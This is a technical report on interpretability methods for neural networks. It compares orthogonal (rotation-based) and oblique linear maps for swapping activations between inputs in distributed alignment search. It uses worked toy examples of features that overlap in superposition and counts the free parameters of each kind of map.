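# Orthogonal and oblique linear maps for interventions on features in superposition

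## Background: swapping part of an activation, and features that share dimensions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. In a common experiment, they copy part of the network's internal state from one input into the processing of another, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They have to decide what counts as a part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the internal state and copies some of the rotated coordinates. A rotation preserves right angles, so the copied part is always perpendicular to the part that stays. According to research on superposition, however, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features'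 directions cannot all be perpendicular. If this is correct, copying rotated coordinates may carry over more than the intended feature, or less.

### Activations, directions and overlap

A neural network processes an input in layers. An activation is the list of $d$ numbers that the network computes at one chosen place for one input, and each position in the list is a neuron. The small networks below have $d = 2$ or $d = 16$, and the language model BERT-base has $d = 768$. An activation is also an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, so it has a length and makes angles with other arrows.

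The inner product of two such arrows, $\langle u, v\rangle = \sum_i u_i v_i$, multiplies them position by position and adds the results. For arrows of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another.

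A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a simple way for a network to represent many of them at once. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the feature's current value $x_i$:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

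The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear.

An obvious way to read feature $i$ back is to take the inner product of the activation with $w_i$. If every direction has length one, the result is

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The first term is the wanted value. The second is interference from the other features present, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ with the feature being read. This term is zero when the feature directions are perpendicular.

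### Testing an algorithm by swaps

Causal abstraction is the theory behind the swapping experiments. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and tests whether parts of the network play the roles of those variables. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether four objects meet this condition: either the first two match and the last two match, or neither pair matches. One algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another stores only the first object as an intermediate variable and does all the comparisons in the final step. Both give the right output on every input, so a researcher can't distinguish them by outputs alone.

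An interchange intervention tests whether a network computes its answer in the same way as a given algorithm. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and lets the network continue. The matching operation in the algorithm sets one variable to its value on the source input and recomputes the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network, at least for the parts and inputs tested. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat lower scores as degrees of approximate faithfulness. They also point out that IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, so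 any information it adds comes from swaps between different inputs.

Earlier work assigned each variable its own set of neurons. This assumed that variables occupy separate neurons, and researchers had to search through the possible assignments, whose number grows very quickly with the size of the layer. DAS drops the assumption and replaces the search with gradient descent.

### How DAS works

The researcher picks a layer, a number $k$ of dimensions for the variable, and a starting rotation. Then the procedure runs as follows.

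1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, and its inverse is its transpose $R^\top$.
3. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network compute its output from there.
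5. Compare that output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With $P$ for the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big].$$

When an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and each block can take its values from a different source input. Usually some coordinates are left over, and these keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as containing activity that doesn't affect the behavior under study. In the paper's more general version of the method, an invertible alignment map, such as a rotation, turns the activation into coordinates for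 the variables, and the researcher scores the result by IIA on held-out swaps.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to perfect accuracy on the task with two pairs of objects, then looked for the two "match" variables in its first hidden layer, which had 16 neurons in one version. With an intervention size of eight dimensions, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A search through groups of neighboring neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron assignment closest to a learned rotation reached 0.73, where guessing gives about 0.50. For the rival algorithm, which stores the first object, DAS never scored above 0.55. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for fitting. That is unlikely to explain the gap between the two algorithms, since both were fitted the same way.

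Researchers now apply the method to much larger models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS, a variant that learns $k$ along with the rotation, to study how language models choose a pronoun for a person mentioned earlier. It tests three candidate mechanisms: tracking the pronoun the text gave that person, following the gender stereotype of the person's occupation, and repeating the most recent pronoun. In a search over the layers of six models, the best IIA for each mechanism ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

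### A network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees

The smallest example in the 2023 paper shows why the choice of coordinates matters, and every step fits on a page. The task is Boolean conjunction: given two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, answer "true" only if both are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then combines them. The network has two hidden neurons, and its first layer does nothing except turn the input by 20 degrees:

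$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ .$$

It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

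The network gives the correct answer on every input. Suppose the first neuron plays the role of $V_1$, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap sets $V_1$ to true while $V_2$ is already true, so the answer should become "true". In the network, the swap puts 0.60 into the first neuron and leaves 0.94 in the second. The sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". This happens because the first input contributes to both neurons, but the swap moves only its contribution to the first and leaves out the 0.34 that $x_1$ would have added to $h_2$.

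A rotation by −20 degrees undoes the first layer. The new coordinates are $y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ and $y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$, which equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Swapping $y_1$ turns the base (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", matching the algorithm. Every other swap also matches, so the IIA is 100%. The single-neuron swaps failed because the neurons were the wrong axes, so their failure was not evidence about whether the network implements the algorithm.

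A wrong alignment can still have a high IIA. Four possible bases and four possible sources give sixteen swaps of the first neuron, and only the one above fails, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 15/16, or about 94%. Most swaps give the right output because the final threshold hides the error in the activation.

The two inputs also have feature directions in this network, $w_1 = (0.94, 0.34)$ and $w_2 = (-0.34, 0.94)$. Their inner product is zero, so they are perpendicular, and only because of this could a rotation align both with coordinate axes.

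### Features in superposition

Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to find out when a network would represent features in directions that are not perpendicular. Each model compresses a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes the squared error on each feature, with more weight on features that the experimenters label important. A feature is sparse if it is usually zero; at 80% sparsity, each feature is zero in four out of five inputs.

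In the best-known run, five features had to share two dimensions. When all features were present on every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and discarded the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

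One of the opposite pairs shows how this can help. Two features can share a single dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. If only the first is present, with value 1, the readings are 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and ReLU turns the −1 into the correct answer, 0. If both are present with value 1, they cancel and the network loses both. At 80% sparsity, if the features are independent, exactly one of them is present on 32% of inputs and both on only 4%, so the network gains far more often than it loses. Without the ReLU, the −1 stays as an error, so a purely linear model never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

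In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, while non-neighboring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. When a single feature is present, ReLU removes the negative interference. Positive interference remains, and the trained networks reduce it with a slightly negative offset $b$, adjusting the lengths of the feature directions to compensate. In a space with many dimensions, each overlap can be small because far more directions than dimensions can be nearly perpendicular.

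The 2022 paper states that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) later scaled up the same kind of toy model in *Emergent phases of superposition*, training it on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on an average input. Narrow models left out some features, while models above a critical width represented all of them. At every width they report, the models represented more features than they had dimensions, so some features had to overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four open families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters and concluded that all are in strong superposition. Their evidence concerns the vectors that the output layer assigns to tokens (words and pieces of words). These vectors are a convenient stand-in for features, but they are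 not the internal variables that DAS looks for.

### Perpendicular subspaces, overlapping features

In both the 20-degree network and the pentagon, a single neuron responds to several features, so the two are easy to confuse. The 20-degree network is only rotated, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a "trivial" kind of distributed representation because rotating the axes doesn't change the geometry. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, build the same distinction into their definition of superposition. Their definition requires more than neurons that respond to several features. The feature directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

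DAS was designed for the first case and solves it. It is poorly suited to the second because its definition requires the blocks of coordinates it assigns to different variables to be perpendicular, and the swapped block to be perpendicular to the remainder. Suppose a researcher swaps the coordinate along one corner of the pentagon. A neighboring feature with value 1 contributes 0.31 to that coordinate, so the swap removes this contribution from the base and adds whatever the neighbor contributed in the source. The swap is supposed to change one variable in the algorithm, but in the network it changes one feature plus a fraction of others.

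The orthogonality constraint applies only within a single rotation. Trinley and colleagues fitted a separate rotation for each of their three mechanisms, so the resulting subspaces could overlap. They concluded that two of them do, because the rotations for tracking the stated pronoun and for following the stereotype tended to score high and low on the same test sets. They inferred this from behavior and did not measure the angles between the subspaces. Each swapped subspace was still perpendicular to everything its own swap left in place.

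An oblique map, an invertible linear map whose subspaces need not be perpendicular, would remove this requirement. But on a $d$-dimensional activation it would still have only $d$ coordinates to assign, however many features the network has stored.

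## The algebra of orthogonal and oblique swaps

One formula covers every swap that uses an invertible matrix, and it shows what a researcher gives up by restricting that matrix to a rotation.

### A swap as a projection

Let $M$ be an invertible $d \times d$ matrix that turns an activation $h$ into coordinates $Mh$. Let $D$ be the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates. (It was $P$ in the DAS formula above; from here on, $P$ stands for the product defined below.) With $M$ in place of the rotation, the swap becomes

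$$h' = M^{-1}\big[(I-D)Mh_{\text{base}} + DMh_{\text{source}}\big] = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}), \qquad P = M^{-1}DM .$$

So a swap adds part of the difference between source and base to the base activation, and $P$ determines which part.

Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, because $P^2 = M^{-1}DMM^{-1}DM = M^{-1}DM = P$. A matrix with this property is a projection. It moves every point onto one subspace along the directions of another, much as sunlight casts shadows on flat ground. The projection is orthogonal if the two subspaces are at right angles, as when the sun is directly overhead, and oblique otherwise.

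The ground corresponds to the range of $P$, the $k$-dimensional subspace that the swap writes to. The direction of the light corresponds to the null space of $P$, the $(d-k)$-dimensional subspace that the swap leaves unchanged. If the source and base differ only within the null space, the swap changes nothing. The two subspaces are complementary (Černý, 2008, *Characterization of the oblique projector U(VU)†V with application to constrained least squares*), which means that they meet only at zero and together span the space. Every activation is therefore the sum of a vector from the range and a vector from the null space, in exactly one way. The swap adds the source's range part to the base's null-space part.

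The swap depends on $M$ only through these two subspaces. *Analytic bundle structure on the idempotent manifold* (Leung and Ng, 2020) notes that each pair of complementary subspaces has exactly one projection onto the first along the second, so two alignment maps that share both subspaces give identical swaps on all inputs. Doubling a swapped coordinate has no effect, because $M^{-1}$ halves it again. Mixing the swapped coordinates with one another, or the unswapped ones with one another, cancels in the same way. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) extended DAS from rotations to linear maps to study how small networks count. Its maps also add a learned offset to every activation, which cancels in the swap because source and base both receive it.

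### Reading vectors and writing vectors

The projection has a second form that separates its two jobs. Let the columns of $A$ be the first $k$ rows of $M$, and let $U$ consist of the first $k$ columns of $M^{-1}$. Then $P = UA^\top$, and the swap becomes

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + U\big(A^\top h_{\text{source}} - A^\top h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The columns of $A$ are the reading vectors, whose inner products with an activation give the variable's $k$ values. The columns of $U$ are the writing vectors, along which the swap adds the changes in those values. Because $MM^{-1} = I$, we have $A^\top U = I$, so adding a writing vector to an activation raises the corresponding value by one and leaves the other $k-1$ values unchanged.

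The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so $U$ and $A$ are then the same matrix $V$, and

$$P = VV^\top, \qquad V^\top V = I .$$

An orthogonal swap must read and write along the same vectors. With a general invertible map, the read and write vectors can differ as long as $A^\top U = I$. For instance, whitening the activations before rotating them usually produces a combined map that is oblique in the network's own coordinates.

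Geiger and colleagues' formal definition of a distributed swap is less restrictive than the method they used. It accepts any invertible function as the map and requires the subspaces to be perpendicular only in the new coordinates. The subspaces are also perpendicular in the original activation space only when the map is a rotation, which Geiger and colleagues assume from that point on. Grant and colleagues worked out what happens when the map is not a rotation. One of their algorithms has two variables, a count and a phase (whether the network is still observing tokens or already responding). If the map is a rotation, anything along the phase's writing vectors has no effect on the reading of the count. With a general linear map, those vectors may not be perpendicular to the count's writing vectors, and reading the count then requires subtracting the phase's contribution.

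Černý gives a formula for an oblique swap built from any choice of the two subspaces. In the notation used here, it is $P = U(A^\top U)^{-1}A^\top$, which works whenever $A^\top U$ is invertible. A researcher could take the writing vectors from one method and the reading vectors from another, and the factor $(A^\top U)^{-1}$ would correct the scale.

Every rotation is an invertible matrix, but whether a linear alternative to DAS includes all of its swaps depends on how the researcher parameterizes the matrix. Grant and colleagues describe their trained matrix as a product $GS$, where $G$ is symmetric and positive definite and $S$ is diagonal. In two dimensions with one swapped coordinate, write $p$ and $r$ for the diagonal entries of $G$ and $q$ for its off-diagonal entry. The top-left entry of $P$ is then $pr/(pr - q^2)$, which is never below 1. For an orthogonal projection, the same entry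 is the square of one component of a unit vector, which is never above 1. The two families therefore share only the swap of a single neuron. The swap that solved the 20-degree network has a top-left entry of 0.88, so the matrices $GS$ can't reproduce it. A similar argument in higher dimensions shows that the only orthogonal swap in this family copies $k$ individual neurons, so neither family contains the other.

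### Counting the free parameters

Most of the parameters in a general invertible linear map have no effect on the swap. The map's matrix has $d^2$ entries, which is about 16.8 million for $d = 4096$, a common width in language models.

A $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix has $d^2$ entries that must satisfy $d(d+1)/2$ independent equations, which leaves $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 8.4 million here (*Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization*, 2026). But many of these matrices give the same swap, because the swap depends only on the subspace spanned by the first $k$ columns. *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (2020) treats all orthogonal matrices that share this subspace as a single point. Choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers, because each of its $k$ directions can tilt toward any of the $d-k$ dimensions outside it. *Lectures on Differential Topology*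 (2019) reaches the same number by counting the parameters needed to specify a symmetric projection matrix of rank $k$. These projection matrices are exactly the matrices $VV^\top$.

For oblique swaps, start with the $d^2$ entries of $M$ and subtract the changes that have no effect. These are the $k^2$ ways of mixing the swapped coordinates and the $(d-k)^2$ ways of mixing the others:

$$d^2 - k^2 - (d-k)^2 = 2k(d-k).$$

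The factor of two follows from Leung and Ng's result that each projection corresponds to a subspace together with a linear map from that subspace to its orthogonal complement. Choosing the subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers. The linear map, which determines how far the null space tilts away from perpendicular, takes $k(d-k)$ more.

| Swapped dimensions $k$ ($d = 4096$) | Orthogonal, $k(d-k)$ | Oblique, $2k(d-k)$ |
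|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 8,190 |
| 16 | 65,280 | 130,560 |
| 256 | 983,040 | 1,966,080 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 8,388,608 |

An invertible matrix still has twice as many effective parameters as a rotation when a single map handles several variables. With two variables of 16 dimensions each and 4,064 dimensions left over, the counts are 260,608 and 130,304. An oblique swap is therefore more flexible than an orthogonal one, but by much less than the size of the matrix suggests.

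### Two overlapping features

The smallest case in which the extra freedom matters has two features in two dimensions. Their directions have length one and overlap $c$:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \big(c, \sqrt{1-c^2}\big).$$

An input with feature values $(x_1, x_2)$ produces the activation $x_1u_1 + x_2u_2$. Let $c = 0.5$, so the directions are 60 degrees apart and $u_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. Swapping variable 1 should produce an activation that carries $x_1$ from the source and $x_2$ from the base. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the source values minus the base values.

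The only vector in the plane that reads $x_1$ correctly, with an inner product of 1 with $u_1$ and 0 with $u_2$, is $a_1 = \big(1, -c/\sqrt{1-c^2}\big) = (1, -0.58)$. It points 30 degrees away from $u_1$ because it must be perpendicular to $u_2$. An orthogonal swap uses the same vector to read and write, so that vector must point along $a_1$, along $u_1$, or somewhere in between.

Suppose the orthogonal swap uses the feature direction $u_1$. The inner product of $u_1$ with the difference between source and base is $\delta_1 + c\,\delta_2$, and the swap adds this amount along $u_1$. Variable 2 keeps its base value, but variable 1 ends up at its source value plus $c\,\delta_2$.

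Now suppose the swap uses the direction of $a_1$, scaled to unit length. The reading does not depend on variable 2, and variable 1 ends up with exactly its source value. But the swap also writes along this direction, which mixes the two features. It adds $\delta_1 u_1 - c\,\delta_1 u_2$, so variable 2 changes by $-c\,\delta_1$ when it should have stayed fixed.

The oblique swap reads with $a_1$ and writes along $u_1$, so $P = u_1a_1^\top$. It adds $\delta_1u_1$ and nothing else.

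| Swap of variable 1 | New $x_1$ | New $x_2$ | Base (0, 1), source (1, 0) | Base (0, 0), source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along $u_1$ | source value $+\,c\,\delta_2$ | base value | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Orthogonal, along $a_1$ | source value | base value $-\,c\,\delta_1$ | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Oblique | source value | base value | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The last two columns give the resulting feature values for $c = 0.5$. The base (0, 1) has activation (0.5, 0.87), and the source (1, 0) has activation (1, 0). The swap along $u_1$ copies the first neuron's value from the source and produces (1, 0.87). The correct activation is (1.5, 0.87), because feature 2 should still contribute 0.5 to the first neuron. The swap removed that contribution when it replaced the neuron's whole base value.

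Each orthogonal swap has either the correct null space or the correct subspace to write to, but not both. The swap along $u_1$ writes to the correct line, but its null space is the line perpendicular to $u_1$ instead of the line through $u_2$. The swap along $a_1$ has the correct null space but writes to the wrong line. The error along $u_1$ disappears whenever source and base agree on variable 2, so an experiment that uses only such pairs would never reveal it. The error along $a_1$ appears whenever variable 1 changes.

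Even here, the oblique projection $u_1a_1^\top$ can stretch a vector by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, whereas an orthogonal projection never lengthens one. The factor is 1.15 for $c = 0.5$ and 7.1 for $c = 0.99$. If the activations also contain noise that neither feature explains, the oblique swap can amplify it by the same factor. Because the factor grows without bound as $c$ approaches 1, oblique maps add more freedom than the parameter count indicates.

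### Why no orthogonal swap is exact

Projecting onto a direction between $u_1$ and $a_1$ does not remove the error. A swap of variable 1 is exact for all inputs only if it copies feature 1 completely and ignores feature 2, that is, if $Pu_1 = u_1$ and $Pu_2 = 0$. A rank-one orthogonal projection has the form $P = vv^\top$, where $v$ has length one. Its output always lies along $v$, so $Pu_1 = u_1$ requires $v$ to be parallel to $u_1$, and $Pu_2 = 0$ requires $v$ to be perpendicular to $u_2$. Both conditions can hold only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, which means $c = 0$.

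Swapping more dimensions does not help either. Any orthogonal projection equals its own transpose, so if the swap is exact, then

$$c = \langle u_1, u_2\rangle = \langle Pu_1, u_2\rangle = \langle u_1, Pu_2\rangle = 0 .$$

This argument makes no reference to $k$ or $d$.

The result concerns the activation, but the network's output depends on what later layers read from it. In a space with spare dimensions, an orthogonal swap can give later layers exactly the right values and still produce the wrong activation. For example, the two features can lie in a three-dimensional space whose third coordinate is zero on every real input, with $c = 0.5$ as before. If later layers read variable 1 with $(1, -0.58, 0.67)$ and variable 2 with $(0, 1.15, 1)$, both readings are correct on real inputs, because the third entry always multiplies zero. An orthogonal swap along $(0.75, -0.43, 0.5)$ then changes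 the reading of variable 1 by exactly $\delta_1$ and leaves the reading of variable 2 unchanged. But it adds $0.75\,\delta_1$ of feature 1, $-0.375\,\delta_1$ of feature 2, and $0.375\,\delta_1$ in the third coordinate. These errors cancel in the readings, so a swap can get a perfect behavioral score without isolating the feature.

### How a threshold hides the error

These errors shrink in proportion to the overlap. For $c = 0.1$, swapping with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0) gives (0.9, 1) along $u_1$ and (1, 0.9) along $a_1$, where the correct result is (1, 1). With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), the results are (1.1, 0) and (1, −0.1) instead of (1, 0).

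As in the 20-degree network, a threshold can keep these errors from lowering the IIA. Suppose the later layers compute the same Boolean conjunction, reading both variables correctly and answering "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For $c = 0.5$, each orthogonal swap fails on two of the sixteen combinations of base and source, so its IIA is 14/16, or 87.5%. The swap along $u_1$ fails when variable 1 is true in the source and variable 2 is true in the base but false in the source, because the sum should be 2 and is only 1.5. For $c = 0.1$, the sum in those cases is 1.9, still above the threshold, and all three swaps have an IIA of 100%. In this network, IIA can't detect any overlap below 0.2, even though the swap along $u_1$ writes a wrong value on eight of the sixteen combinations whatever the size of the overlap.

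A threshold can even rank two swaps in the wrong order. When $c = 0.5$ and the swap uses the direction halfway between $u_1$ and $a_1$, at −15 degrees, each variable picks up 0.29 times the change in the other and has a smaller error of 0.08 times its own change. The squared error, added over the two variables and averaged over the sixteen swaps, falls from 0.125 to 0.089. But the IIA also falls, to 13/16, because two of the failing sums are 1.79. This misranking probably would not affect training, since DAS minimizes a smooth loss and researchers compute IIA afterwards.

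Small overlaps cause errors more easily when variables have many possible values. If variable 1 is a count that later layers round to the nearest whole number, and variable 2 is another count, an overlap of 0.1 is enough to change the answer once the second count differs by six. Grant and colleagues used counts from 1 to 20 and scored a trial as correct only if the most probable token was right at every position that the task determines. This score is still thresholded, but it misses fewer errors. They found that the IIA of rotations tended to rise as they made their recurrent networks wider. They speculate that variables are more likely to have perpendicular subspaces when there are more dimensions, but they did not test this. The sixteen-swap example suggests that the overlaps may instead have become small enough to stay below the threshold without reaching zero.

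### Subspaces fitted one variable at a time

The variables' subspaces have to be perpendicular only if a researcher fits them with a single rotation. In the two-feature example, if such a rotation gives variable 1 the direction $u_1$, then variable 2 gets $(0, 1)$, the direction of its reading vector $a_2$. The swap of variable 1 then picks up part of variable 2, and the swap of variable 2 shifts variable 1. The rotation can instead give each variable its halfway direction, at −15 and 75 degrees, which are also perpendicular.

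If the two variables are fitted separately, variable 1 can use the direction $u_1$ and variable 2 can use the direction $u_2$, 60 degrees away. Both swaps are still orthogonal, but each can use the direction that best suits its variable.

The angle between separately fitted subspaces is also a poor measure of how much the features overlap, because the same two features can give different inner products. If both fits recover the feature directions, the inner product is 0.5, which is the true overlap. If both recover the reading vectors, it is −0.5. If one recovers a feature direction and the other a reading vector, it is 0.

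Combining the two orthogonal swaps also causes problems. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1) for both variables, swapping along $u_1$ and then $u_2$ gives (1.5, 0.75), while the opposite order gives (0.75, 1.5). Copying both variables should give (1, 1). The two oblique swaps do this in either order because neither changes the variable that the other sets.

### Weights that decode a signal and the pattern it produces

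Neuroscientists encountered the difference between reading and writing vectors long before DAS. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) addressed researchers who trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign of where the activity of interest was located. Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up across measurement channels a pattern. In this report's terms, a filter is a reading vector and a pattern is a writing vector.

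Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second channel. The two differ because a filter has to suppress everything else as well as amplify its signal. An orthogonal swap along the filter would add half of any change in the signal to the first channel and subtract the other half from the second. The decoded signal would be right, but the recorded distractor would have changed too.

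In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the average of the first channel. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. Yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

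Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. With as many filters as channels, the patterns are the columns of the inverse transpose of the filter matrix, which is the relation $A^\top U = I$ again. With fewer filters, the formula in the present notation is

$$U = \Sigma_h A\,\Sigma_z^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_z$ is that of the values read. For a single variable, the pattern is the covariance between each neuron and the reading, divided by the variance of the reading.

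This formula gives the feature direction needed for writing only under certain conditions. Suppose the two features in the example have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4 across inputs. The reading vector $a_1$ still returns $x_1$ exactly, but the formula gives $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$ instead of $u_1$, because feature 2 tends to be present when feature 1 is. An oblique swap that writes along this pattern shifts variable 2 by $0.4\,\delta_1$. Reading both variables together fixes the problem in this example, but in general it requires a reading vector for every feature, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. Haufe and colleagues warn that the quality of a pattern is limited by the quality of the decomposition it comes from.

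A signal's prominence in certain neurons is also not enough reason to copy those neurons. In a recurrent network with a 20-dimensional state, Grant and colleagues found two neurons whose activity visibly tracked the count. Swapping just those two gave an IIA of 0.399, and the errors followed no consistent rule.

In language models, the angle between reading and writing vectors can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains linear classifiers on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run will recover the correct answer. Across 25 tasks and three layers per model, the median cosine between the classifier's weights and the corresponding pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees). The pattern was almost identical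 to the difference between the average successful and average failed activations, with a median cosine of 0.99. The paper therefore builds its interventions from averages rather than classifier weights.

In the two-feature example, a cosine of 0.30 between $a_1$ and $u_1$ would require an overlap of about 0.95. In thousands of dimensions, though, many small overlaps and correlated noise can together tilt a reading vector just as far, so the measured cosine is not evidence of such a large overlap. Even so, an oblique swap with this reading vector and this pattern could stretch a difference by a factor of 3.3 in LLaMA and 4.3 in Qwen. The reading vectors also varied more than the patterns did. When the researchers trained each classifier five times on different subsets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99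 for the patterns. These classifiers distinguish success from failure, and the same numbers may not hold for variables that DAS found by swapping. If they do, the data would determine an oblique swap's writing direction much more precisely than its reading direction.

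## Why DAS uses rotations, and which inner product defines perpendicular

In an appendix to the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues say that the method doesn't, in principle, need an orthogonal matrix. They consider using an invertible nonlinear function instead, which would suit a variable that the network stores along a curved surface. They expect such functions to be hard to find and, because the connections within a network are linear, rarely necessary. They don't discuss oblique linear maps.

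The definitions in the DAS paper and in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* require only a change of variables with an exact inverse. If an oblique map passes the test for every possible swap, the algorithm is as faithful a simplification of the network as it would be under a rotation.

### What a rotation guarantees

The appendix gives one reason for keeping the matrix orthogonal, which is that the search then concerns "rotation rather than scaling". This reason matters less for a swap, because stretching the coordinates after the rotation cancels out. Stretching the activation before the rotation, however, changes which directions are perpendicular. The constraint therefore rules out some harmless stretches along with the ones that would make the swap oblique.

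The stronger reasons for using rotations are numerical. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so researchers never have to invert a matrix. A general matrix can become nearly singular during training, and the entries of its inverse then become very large and magnify rounding errors. A rotation can't become nearly singular because it preserves every length, which also limits how far a swap can move an activation.

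In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat exact invertibility as an advantage of orthogonal matrices. RAVEL is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. One method it tests is a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and back. The activation loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even before any swap. The other methods use orthogonal matrices and lose nothing beyond rounding error. But an oblique map that is far from singular also loses almost nothing, so this comparison favors invertible matrices in general.

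Rotations are also easy to search over. Geiger and colleagues use an orthogonal parameterization that comes with the software library PyTorch. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes another way to do it, in a study that compares the axes of different representations. Every rotation can take the form

$$R = \exp(S), \qquad S^\top = -S,$$

where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. The $d(d-1)/2$ entries of $S$ above the diagonal can take any values, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them, starting from $S = 0$, which is no rotation at all. The formula leaves out reflections, but DAS doesn't need them, because flipping the sign of a coordinate cancels in the swap.

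A researcher doesn't need the whole rotation, because the swap $h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ uses only the $k$ columns of $V$. Geiger and colleagues note that finding a two-dimensional variable in a 512-dimensional activation takes roughly 1,024 parameters in this form, compared with 262,144 for the full matrix. For the joined activations of all of BERT-base's tokens, the full matrix would have about 15.4 billion parameters. One method in RAVEL, an adversarial linear probe, similarly learns $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, and other perpendicular vectors then fill the rest of the space. An oblique swap can use the same shortcut, but it needs $k$ reading vectors and $k$ writing vectors.

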